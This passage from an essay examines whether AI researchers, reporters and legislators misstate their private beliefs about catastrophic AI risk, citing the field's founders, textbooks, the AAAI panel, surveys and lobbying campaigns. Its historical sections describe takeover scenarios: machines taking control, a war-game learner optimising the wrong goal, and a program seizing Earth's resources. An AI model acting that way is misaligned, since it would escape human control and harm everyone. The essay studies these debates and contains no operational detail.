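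The method needs a large sample. If individual counts have a standard deviation of about 1, reliably detecting a 10% rate takes roughly 3,100 respondents for each version of the statement, more than AI Impacts has had in any round of its survey. A survey limited to the leading companies, where the accusation is most specific, could detect the behaviour only if it were much more common than 10%.

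## What students and new researchers were taught

Many AI researchers have never examined the arguments for catastrophe. Kuran's account of how a doubt disappears between generations could explain this only if early researchers feared losing control of AI but thought it unwise to say so. Their students would then have learned the subject without the fear and had nothing to pass on. But several of the field's founders expressed that fear in public.

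### The founders' warnings

Alan Turing, who worked out the mathematical foundations of computing, raised the subject on a BBC radio discussion programme. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), he assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He thought they would soon surpass human abilities, and that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". He also predicted great opposition from intellectuals, because they would fear for their jobs.

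In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in Science in 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a more specific warning about a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what its owners want, the machine may earn a winning score at the cost of everything they care about, including their country's survival. Wiener compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom fetch water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. Researchers now call this the alignment problem. Wiener repeated the warning to a much larger audience in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, where he said there was "definitely" a danger of computers getting the upper hand if people didn't take a realistic attitude.

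I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine that surpasses people at everything designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. In 1965 he called the first such machine the last invention anyone need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He found it curious that people made this point "so seldom outside of science fiction", and Russell quoted the remark to an audience decades later in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. People therefore already rarely discussed the problem in 1965, when the field was about ten years old, and no period of open discussion had come before.

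Several later quotations of Good's sentence leave out his condition about control. A reader on LessWrong noticed that Wikipedia and the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, both omitted it. Scott Alexander's 2015 collection of researchers' warnings, Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, omits it too. MIRI and Alexander wanted people to worry about control, so they had no motive to hide the condition. They probably wanted to shorten a long quotation, but a student who read their version would have thought Good more optimistic than he was.

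Some of the founders' colleagues rejected the warnings. Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program was one of the first to learn to play a game, did so in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. Samuel (1981) praised an earlier paper by Wiener as level-headed because Wiener saw no great harm in computers there, and contrasted it with what he called Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation". Nothing in these comments suggests that Samuel secretly shared the worry. But a student who heard a pioneer call it an obsession would have learned that she could lose some respect for sharing it. In this way, one generation's sincere rejection of a worry can create social pressure on the next.

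### What the standard textbook contained

Most AI students since the mid-1990s have learned from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, and Peter Norvig, later Google's director of research. According to the NZ Herald, more than 1,000 universities have used it to teach millions of students. If the field had made it taboo to mention the fear of losing control of AI, such a widely used textbook would be unlikely to discuss it.

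In the second edition of their textbook (2003), Russell and Norvig listed six risks of developing AI, including that people might lose their jobs or their privacy. The sixth was that "the success of AI might mean the end of the human race." They also wrote that if AI was more likely to do harm than good, its researchers would have a moral duty to redirect their work.

The third edition came out in 2009 with the same list. According to a LessWrong post, *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, the first five risks got a paragraph or two each, and the end of the human race got three and a half pages. Russell and Norvig repeated a suggestion from Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, that a program built to solve a famous mathematical problem might seize all of Earth's resources to build computers for the task. In their first chapter, they wrote that making sure AI is friendly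 to people "is also a concern".

Students could easily have missed most of this. The long discussion came in chapter 26 of 27, after hundreds of pages on search, logic and learning, and a lecturer short of time would presumably have dropped it before any of those topics. A textbook is good evidence of what its authors felt free to publish, but much weaker evidence of what teachers taught.

Russell later decided that the problem was in the rest of the book. The field usually gives a machine a fixed objective to pursue as well as it can, an approach he calls the standard model. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he argued that this approach will become less and less tenable because people cannot specify what they want completely and correctly. He proposed machines that remain uncertain about the true objective and therefore defer to people. While preparing the fourth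 edition, which he dates to 2021, he said that he and Norvig had "got it all wrong", the NZ Herald reported.

For 25 years, the book taught students to build machines in a way its lead author now considers dangerous. He changed his mind and said so, so this was error rather than falsification. The effect on learners could still resemble the one Kuran described, because former students who teach from their old notes may sincerely continue to teach the standard model.

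### The AAAI panel of 2008 to 2009

While Russell and Norvig were finishing their third edition, AAAI, the field's main American society, was preparing to reassure the public. In 2008 its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, many of them among the best-known researchers of the time. According to the Deccan Herald's *Oversmart robots have scientists worried*, Horvitz felt that the field would eventually have to make "some sort of statement" because people outside it were becoming more vocal about intelligent machines.

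In August 2009, the chairs summarised the findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling outsiders about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave. Some members wanted a more precise definition of an intelligence explosion, and the chairs expected such technical work to help clarify how likely one was. The subgroup therefore proposed telling the public that the chance was low before anyone had done the work that might establish it.

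The chairs referred to a rationale for scientists' comfort but did not state it. They came closest when they wrote that AI researchers openly called the field's progress somewhat disappointing. A student could not have checked the panel's reasoning, so if she believed its conclusion, she held a soft belief.

She would also not have known that the chair of the group on long-term control disagreed. According to Slate Star Codex, the chair was David McAllester, a professor in Chicago. He considered it inevitable that machines would learn to design better versions of themselves, and told a newspaper that this would be an "incredibly dangerous scenario". At the panel he told a colleague that it could happen within a couple of decades. Horvitz and Selman gave no count of opinions and named no dissenters. IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009) records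 that six panellists presented highlights at the field's international conference that July, and McAllester was not one of them.

There is no sign that anybody misrepresented their beliefs here. McAllester had stated his view in public, and "overall skepticism" may well have been a fair description of the other 24. Two of them, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, were still publicly arguing against the worry years later, which suggests they meant it. But when a summary reports only the majority view, readers are as unlikely to learn of the dissent as if the dissenters had stayed silent. A student in 2009 could have read in her textbook that AI's success might end the human race, then been told by the field's professional society that experts were comfortable.

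### Three explanations for the quiet

One explanation is that the systems were too weak for anyone to fear. In 1962 Good himself wrote, in a passage quoted by Open Philanthropy (2016), that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. McAllester recalled that John McCarthy, another founder of the field, used to tell people that human-level AI would arrive in five to five hundred years. With a range like that, a student choosing a thesis topic could reasonably leave the problem to someone else. Russell thought weak systems were a poor reason for confidence. He pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford asserted that nobody would ever extract atomic energy, and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard invented the chain reaction that made it possible. Even if Russell was right about what researchers should have thought, most were probably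 quiet because they saw nothing to worry about.

Some researchers also kept quiet about AI risk because they sincerely rejected the arguments. Yann LeCun called the intelligence explosion so far off that "we can write science fiction about it". Horvitz compared expecting an automated receptionist to take over the world with expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. When interviewers pressed them, both men added that somebody should prepare for the danger even if it was unlikely. Their public position was therefore milder than outright dismissal, and they had no obvious reason to invent it.

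The evidence for a social penalty comes mainly from researchers' own remarks, most of which Alexander collected in 2015. In the strongest, Russell wrote that senior people who had never shown any concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision in London, said he risked going out on a limb in "proper scientific circles" by stating his belief that superhuman AI might arrive within 20 to 30 years. McAllester wrote that most academics in computer science dismissed any talk of real success in AI.

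These remarks suggest that researchers were penalized for predicting success, whether or not they thought it would be dangerous. AI researchers had a history of promising too much. LeCun wrote in 2013 that hype had "killed AI" four times in five decades, and disappointed funders had often cut research budgets. A researcher who warned that machines might take control was also claiming that machines might become that capable, and her colleagues had learned to distrust such claims. If this is right, the field's caution would have kept extreme optimism out of the public record too.

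Russell's remark is the only one of the three that describes a gap between private and public views, and it is second-hand. He named nobody, and the people he meant had stayed silent rather than offering reassurance. They may also have changed their minds recently, since AI had begun improving quickly around 2012.

Alexander's list is evidence against a severe penalty for discussing superhuman AI. It names ten living researchers who had done so openly, including Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the leading textbook on learning by trial and error, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. But Alexander included only prestigious people, who had the least to lose by looking eccentric. Legg's case is more informative because he first wrote about the power of a superintelligent machine in his doctoral dissertation, before he had that prestige. Still, the fact that one student avoided a serious penalty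 doesn't show how many others decided not to write about the subject.

Scarce funding was another reason to work on something else. In 2015 the two main institutes studying the danger each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). A new graduate who wanted to research the subject had almost nowhere to do it. For the same reason, hardly anyone in those years could have made a career by exaggerating the risk.

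The timing of the change doesn't show whether researchers had been quiet because AI systems were weak or because the subject was embarrassing. The first explanation predicts that they would talk more once systems improved, and the second that they would do so once respectable people took up the subject. Both happened within about three years, as neural networks began to succeed and Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk announced that they were worried. For the decades before 2000, weak systems and sincere rejection seem enough to explain the quiet, because warnings appeared in prominent places and nobody has described hiding one. A social penalty probably contributed in the following 15 years, but no one has measured how much.

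AI researchers had spent decades insisting, against philosophers and others, that machines could match human intelligence. Russell suspected that some had begun to deny this in reaction to worries about the consequences. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, his article on the subject, criticised a report from a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, which suggested that superhuman robots were probably impossible. Such denials could be motivated reasoning, which is sincere, or falsification. Grant applications would help to tell them apart, because a researcher who promised funders human-level AI while telling reporters that it was impossible would have misrepresented her beliefs to one group or the other.

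Students can also feel pressure to hide doubts about AI risk. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compared such doubts with other kinds of scientific scepticism, listed "AI Risk Denialism" among his keywords, and proposed ways to make AI researchers less sceptical. He is sure that the danger is real, so he treats doubt as something to cure. A student who has read that doubters resemble deniers of established science may keep an honest objection to herself, although the risk from AI has not been established as global warming has.

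### What new researchers had heard by 2022

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field. According to Gates's *Interviews*, 92 of them were selected at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. For the earliest interviews, Gates emailed strangers, paid them, spoke to them for 40 to 60 minutes and removed their names from the transcripts, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. The sample suits a test of Kuran's second mechanism because many participants were newcomers. Thirty-eight were doctoral students, and the median age was about 30.

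Three-quarters of these researchers had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. The second figure somewhat understates how many knew of the idea, because some could have known it by another name, such as Friendly AI, the term used in Russell and Norvig's 2009 edition. Still, 62 years after Wiener's article described the problem, most of them did not recognise its usual name.

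Gates then asked them whether highly intelligent systems would fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and whether this was dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 called this argument valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Thirty of the 55 who called it valid had never heard of alignment.

People who have long hidden a belief don't usually argue both sides of it within an hour. These researchers seem to be forming a view for the first time, which is closer to what Kuran called unthought than to what he called unthinkable. But the interviews show only that the thought was absent. Kuran's explanation also requires that someone had earlier suppressed it, and newcomers would have been just as unfamiliar with the idea if their teachers had found the problem remote or unconvincing.

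Many of those who rejected the argument gave reasons. Some expected engineers to catch such failures in testing or to solve the problem during normal development. Others thought that people's goals are just as badly aligned as any machine's, and some said the danger was not theirs to address. These answers are probably sincere, because the interviews were anonymous and none of the answers would have been the polite one to give a stranger who was plainly interested in the risk.

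Five or six months later, 51% of the participants said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. An hour of argument would be unlikely to shift so many people who had already thought the matter through. But these figures are self-reported, and the participants were reporting to the project that had interviewed and paid them. Gates also skipped some questions when people seemed frustrated, and one person classified most of the answers. Nobody presented the sceptical case at similar length, so some participants may have replaced one weakly held belief with another.

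The interviews took place before ChatGPT, and students today would have trouble avoiding the subject of AI risk. They can also study it in a free textbook, *Introduction to AI safety, ethics, and society* (Hendrycks, 2025). Fewer students should now be unaware of the arguments, but those who learn about AI from specialists in its dangers may adopt their teachers' alarm as uncritically as earlier students accepted their teachers' lack of concern.

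### Tracing a belief to a false statement

None of this evidence shows anyone saying something they privately believed was false, so no student's belief can be traced to such a statement. The history contains sincere warnings, sincere rejections, a truncated quotation, a textbook author who changed his mind and a summary that left out a dissenter, any of which could have misled a student.

To show that falsification had shaped a student's belief, a historian would need a record of what the speaker privately thought when he spoke, proof that the student heard or read his statement, and a comparable student who did not. A university archive might contain all three. For example, a professor's letters from 1985 might reveal a fear of losing control of AI, while his lecture notes from the same year call the idea absurd. Another professor might have taught the same course in alternate years without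 mentioning the idea. If the first professor's students were later more dismissive of it than the second's, his false statement would be the likely cause.

An experiment modeled on Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) could test the last step more cleanly. Alexander used the last digit of readers' birth dates to assign them to one of four essays on AI risk or to an unrelated placebo essay, and removed anything that identified the writers. A researcher could instead give one group of students an expert's public statement, a second group a private statement the same expert made at about the same time, and a third group neither. She would ask all three groups about the risk immediately and again a year later. She would also ask the students what they thought the expert really believed, to see whether they corrected for the setting.

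Such an experiment is affordable. If 50% of students who read the private statement called the risk serious, against 40% of those who read the public one, about 385 students in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding pairs of private and public statements would be harder. The best-known pair is Hinton's two estimates from 2024, his own impression and the lower figure he preferred to give. An experiment using them would show how much a student's belief depends on which figure she hears. It would not show what happens when an expert hides the other figure, because Hinton stated both openly.

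## How journalists and policymakers use expert statements

Few journalists or legislators will read a survey of 1,580 AI researchers. A reporter phones two or three people before a deadline, and a legislator may get half an hour with a campaigner or a lobbyist. What journalists and legislators believe about AI risk therefore depends on which experts they happen to hear and whether those experts are candid.

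### Whom reporters call

Companies dominated British news coverage of AI well before ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018), published by the Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research at Oxford, examined eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry and 17% from universities. The Oxford Martin School's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), gave the industry figure as a third of articles instead of a third of sources, so the findings had lost some accuracy before they reached reporters.

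A follow-up, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, looked at which academics get into the news. It counted how often major outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, up to September 2019. In each country, ten people received 70% or more of the mentions, and over half received none. It found no significant link between an academic's citations and press mentions. The 49 academics with company ties, however, received 65% of all mentions, about nine times as many per person as the rest. Company publicity may explain part of that, but companies also hire people who are already famous.

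British reporters told the institute that they go back to people who answer quickly and speak well, because a new source may not supply a usable quotation. Some have traffic targets to meet, some regularly write from press releases, and a few admitted to reworking quotations that another outlet had already printed. An expert who gives one interview can therefore appear in five newspapers, and readers who assume there were five interviews will think they have more evidence than they do.

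If ten people supply most of the academic voices in the news, their candour matters far more to the public than that of the other 140. Reporters also can't quote people who won't talk to them, such as former OpenAI staff whose exit terms forbade criticism. In *The AI stories we tell*, Niamh McIntyre of The Bureau of Investigative Journalism describes structural barriers to holding private AI companies to account.

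Later counts disagree about how far industry still dominates. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. She noticed that the Times tended to call company employees experts, while it cast academics and campaigners as sceptics regardless of what they claimed.

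In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues studied 905 articles about text-generating AI that ten German newspapers published between November 2022 and April 2024. Of the 1,247 speakers they counted, 30% came from business, 30% from science and 12% from politics. Among speakers with some expertise in the technology, about 41% built AI systems and only 20% studied how the systems work. The last two figures are rough because the coders agreed only moderately on who had which expertise.

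Whom a reporter quotes seems to affect the tone of an article and the impression it leaves on readers. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) reports that three leading US dailies covered AI cautiously overall, but more positively when only developers or vendors were discussing their own tools. In Denmark, the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) rated 47% of 498 articles about AI in companies as positive and a smaller share as negative. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study that found more tension and uncertainty in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers than critics of AI hype had assumed. None of this is evidence that sources misstate their beliefs, since vendors who praise their own products usually mean it.

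The press also covers some AI companies much more than others. In 12,000 articles from 2025, OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of individual AI companies and Anthropic 4%, according to *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) by Carma, which sells media measurement to companies. Amodei's warnings may have been frank, but most of this coverage was about companies other than his.

### How often extinction comes up

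Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles about AI's harms, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7% mentioned existential risks, a category that included loss of control. Half mentioned societal risks, such as lost jobs and faked election material. Existential risks came up in fewer than 3% of all 42,853 articles on AI that they collected. In a sample that people had also labelled, the model put about 15% of the harms in a plainly wrong category.

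Whether 7% is too little depends on the comparison. In AI Impacts' survey, half the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, which readers of these newspapers would be unlikely to guess. But only 3.4% of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named existential risk as their greatest worry, and by that standard the newspapers covered it generously. Newspapers mostly report recent events rather than possible future ones, so the low share doesn't show that worried experts were keeping quiet.

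Coverage also differed a little by politics, with existential risks appearing in 9.1% of articles about harms in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% in left-leaning ones. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same researchers looked more closely at 7,893 articles from 69 US outlets. When writing about the safety of AI systems, right-leaning outlets tended to discuss extinction or the loss of control over civilisation, while left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable systems with guardrails that users could easily break. The researchers illustrated this contrast with examples but did not measure how common it was, and they could retrieve fewer than a fifth of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls. Still, readers of different outlets could come away worried about different AI risks even if every quoted expert was sincere.

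### One expert from each side

The German articles that quoted anyone on AI quoted about two people each. Lüders and colleagues did not record whether those people disagreed. But a reporter who has room for two experts and wants to be fair may well choose one who fears AI and one who doesn't.

Suppose that 90 of 100 experts think the risk is small and 10 think it is grave. Two experts picked at random would disagree only 18% of the time, and 81% of the time both would think the risk is small. A reporter who always quotes one expert from each side presents a disagreement every time. After ten such articles, a reader has seen ten experts on each side and may conclude that the field is evenly split. She would have seen the same split if 90 of the 100 had thought the risk was grave, so she can learn from the articles that both camps exist but not how large each one is.

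False balance and falsification can also offset each other. If 40 of 100 experts are privately worried but only 20 admit it, an accurate count of public statements gives 20%. An article that gives both sides equal space suggests 50%, which is closer to the true 40%. This offset disappears only when the pressure on experts to hide their worry is so strong that the reporter can't find a worried one willing to be quoted.

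The problem is worse when reporters quote probabilities, because the liveliest argument is between people at the extremes. If a reporter quoted Marc Andreessen's 0% and Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%, a reader who averaged them would get about 50%. The mean answer in AI Impacts' latest survey was 18% and the median was 10%. Readers would learn more about expert opinion from those two figures than from the two quotations.

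Headlines have room for even less detail. BNN Bloomberg's headline about Geoffrey Hinton gave a 50-50 chance that AI "outsmarts humanity", and someone skimming it could easily remember the number as his estimate of the chance of extinction. This mistake can happen even when the expert is sincere and the editor is honest.

Kuran's theory applies to journalists as well as to their sources. A reporter who privately finds extinction plausible might call it science fiction in print to avoid looking gullible to her editor. Another who finds it silly might call it likely, because frightening stories attract readers. Neutral reporting isn't falsification, because readers know that a news article doesn't state the reporter's own beliefs. Content studies cannot detect falsification by reporters, since they measure only what was printed. The Reuters Institute has interviewed reporters, but about how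 they find sources. To detect falsification, an interviewer would have to ask reporters what they believe about the risk, under a promise of anonymity, and compare the answers with their opinion pieces.

### What officials hear

Legislators hear experts at hearings, in private briefings, through advisers and in official reports. A hearing is the most public of these but includes the fewest experts. If expert opinion were evenly split, three witnesses picked at random would all agree a quarter of the time. Committees don't pick at random, and one witness can change the impression a hearing gives, as Jason Matheny's "I don't know" may have done in the Senate in 2023.

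The people who get private meetings with officials are even less typical of the field. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Industry had 84, civil society 12 and academics one. These counts measure access, and officials don't necessarily believe the lobbyists they meet. But an official who relied on those meetings would have learned little about what university researchers think.

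An official synthesis should do better, because its writers can describe the whole range of opinion. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 30 governments back. Its first full edition, in January 2025, described wide disagreement among experts about how likely a loss of control is. When Bengio announced a shorter update that October, Connor Leahy complained of the "complete absence (even downplay)" of superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control. Even if he was right, that would be selective emphasis. There are reasons to leave old arguments out of a short update on recent developments, and Bengio warns about extinction under his own name, though a minister who read only the update would not know that.

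A synthesis can't include studies that companies withhold, and when many governments back it, readers may be less likely to wonder what is missing.

Outsiders also inform officials through consultations, such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance, which received 1,534 submissions. An advocate who runs an AI safety think tank searched them for exact phrases and found that fewer than 1% discussed existential risk explicitly. A reader pointed out that about 7% raised loss of control in some form. The advocate attributed the low number to self-censorship, but it would be just as low if most of the organisations didn't believe in the danger or worked on other issues.

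The same advocate had better, first-hand evidence of self-censorship from a different consultation. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for international red lines on AI, wrote a joint submission that named no specific risk. They feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the rest. The advocate's organisation spent two weeks trying to get the risks named, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. The group omitted risks its members took seriously without denying them, but officials reading the joint text could not have told whether the omission reflected caution or lack of concern.

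### How much legislators know

In mid-2026 the same advocate estimated that 40 current members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. That was up from a handful in early 2023, supposedly doubling every five and a half months. These figures are hard to reconcile, because growing from five members to 40 takes three doublings, or about 16 months at that rate, so the number could not have started growing until early 2025. The total is also generous, because it includes members with only a basic grasp of the subject. The advocate said about three members had engaged much more deeply, and mentioned bills by Senators Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders.

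Counts of public statements can't measure private belief. Many of the other 495 members might be worried and say nothing, or hardly any might be. The advocate's impression from meetings suggests that most had not thought about AI risk. At a typical first meeting, the senior policymaker had never had a serious conversation about it, and the same was true of at least a third of the policymakers the advocate met at international forums. Nobody recorded these meetings systematically, the officials were not a random sample, and the advocate runs an organisation that does this kind of briefing, an interest the advocate openly declared. If the impression is right, though, most of these officials had heard almost nothing from experts either way, so false reassurance had not misled them.

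Officials may also discount a warning too heavily when they do hear one. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed many specialists, the advocate found that ministerial staff became more interested in cybersecurity but suspected the company of marketing and asked whether the rest was just hype.

### A campaign in the British parliament

The fullest account of how legislators form a view comes from a lobbying campaign. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave for the campaign group ControlAI between September 2024 and February 2026. She briefed the parliamentarian in person at 126 of them and only staff at the other 14. About 42% of the meetings were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh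 and Northern Irish legislatures.

ControlAI asked parliamentarians to support a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. It opened by citing Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who had called the risk of extinction a global priority. When ControlAI first circulated the statement, several MPs and staff members predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed, roughly 6% of those eligible.

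The insiders had therefore misjudged their colleagues, much as the young men in Saudi Arabia misjudged their peers' views on women working. García Martínez writes that many signers had been unfamiliar with the topic a year earlier, so they more likely formed a view during the campaign than revealed a fear of extinction they had been hiding. Signers also didn't have to fear extinction themselves. The statement attributes the warning about extinction to other people, so an MP who only wanted stricter rules for AI could sign it.

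The growth in support has more than one possible explanation. The first signers were the hardest to get, because no one else had signed and taking a stance seemed riskier. Numbers rose steadily from about 10 to between 40 and 50. After that, supporters introduced colleagues, constituents wrote in, and each new signature took less effort. Kuran would expect this pattern if some members had privately agreed all along and were waiting for others to sign. An informational cascade, in which later members sign mainly because earlier ones did, would produce the same pattern. Or the campaigners may have got better at explaining the problem, as García Martínez says they did.

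Many later signers were probably not firmly convinced. ControlAI then told politicians in Canada, Germany and the United States that dozens of British lawmakers recognised the risk. A Canadian politician persuaded by this was trusting the British lawmakers, some of whom had trusted colleagues, who had trusted a statement about what scientists had said. Each of these people ended up better informed if the scientists were right, but if the scientists had overstated the risk to please their own colleagues, nobody later in the chain could have noticed.

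ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* claims over 200 parliamentarians briefed, two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in Canada. These are the campaign's own totals, and they measure attention better than belief. Co-sponsoring an amendment is better evidence of belief, because an MP has to defend it to her party and to ministers, which she would be less willing to do for a cause she privately thought absurd. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 11 MPs from three parties, including at least two of the campaign's supporters, co-sponsored an amendment on catastrophic AI risk.

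### Politicians who agree only in private

Politicians, like experts, may adjust what they say to suit their audience. Some members of Congress praised Nate Soares's book in private but had not endorsed it publicly. They may have been polite, or they may have been afraid to say publicly what they thought. If they were afraid, anyone who learns about AI from politicians may miss what both experts and politicians left unsaid.

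Suppose again that 40 of 100 experts are worried and half of them hide it, so legislators hear from only 20 worried experts. Suppose also that 20 of 100 legislators come to share the worry and half of them hide it. A student who follows politics then sees 10 worried legislators. She might suspect that politicians are timid and double the number to 20. That is the right figure for legislators but only half the true figure for experts, because she has no reason to suspect that the experts were timid too.

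Politicians can also face pressure to exaggerate their worry about AI. Common Dreams reported in 2026 that 68% of US voters supported a bill to pause AI development, and a legislator with such voters may sound more frightened than she is. If experts hide their worry and politicians exaggerate theirs, an estimate of concern based on both groups' statements could be about right or far too high.

At a House committee hearing on competition with China in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it's safe", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

 

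He may have been stating a firm belief, or choosing words to suit a hearing about a rival power. His colleagues spoke about AGI with a frankness that, according to Transformer, would have been unimaginable a few months earlier, which suggests that raising the subject in Washington had become less risky by then.

### Other explanations for what they believe

Much of what journalists and legislators get wrong about AI risk has a simpler cause than falsification, most obviously a lack of time. British parliamentarians have between two and five staff to cover every subject that comes before them. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who met a congressional office director who needed material explaining what a data centre is, which experts have no reason to hide. If officials are equally ignorant of AI subjects that carry no stigma, pressure on experts can't be the main reason they know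 so little about extinction risk.

Party loyalty seems to matter less than one might expect, at least in Britain, where García Martínez found that a member's background, such as computer science or an interest in environmental problems, shaped a meeting more than party did. Partisan cues may matter more in the United States, given the differences between its left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. If those cues explain legislators' beliefs, legislators should change their minds when their party's leaders do, even if experts' statements stay the same.

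Lobbying is harder to separate from falsification, because lobbyists may misstate what they know. Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to figures that García Martínez quotes, and technology investors and companies were preparing to spend up to $200 million on the 2026 midterm elections. But lobbyists openly speak for their employers, and a sensible legislator discounts what they say. If legislators' views followed their meetings and donations, lobbying would explain it, but falsification by independent experts would mislead even legislators who had met no lobbyists.

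Much official uncertainty about AI risk comes from honest disagreement among researchers. They are divided even in confidential surveys, so a minister who concludes that nobody knows the size of the danger has understood the field fairly well.

Events can change beliefs even if experts are no more willing to speak than before. After the Hugging Face break-in, Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called its test "reckless", and Sanders planned a bipartisan briefing on AI's dangers, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The break-in cannot explain everything, because ControlAI had its 100 supporters five months earlier. Earlier events may have helped. García Martínez mentions sexualised deepfakes, which led some parliamentarians to doubt that existing law was adequate.

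Showing legislators the results of an anonymous survey would not separate these explanations, since they might raise their estimates either because experts had been hiding their fears or only because nobody had told them the numbers before. A better test would compare what the same expert tells the same legislators in a closed session and in a public one, at similar length and within a few weeks. Fear of the outside audience would give her a reason to answer differently, while shortage of time, party loyalty, lobbying and honest disagreement would not. Committees would have to release the closed transcripts eventually, and researchers should compare only her opinions, since a witness behind closed doors can also reveal secret facts. She might still adjust her answer to suit the legislators themselves, in which case the comparison would find only part of the gap between her public statements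 and her private views.
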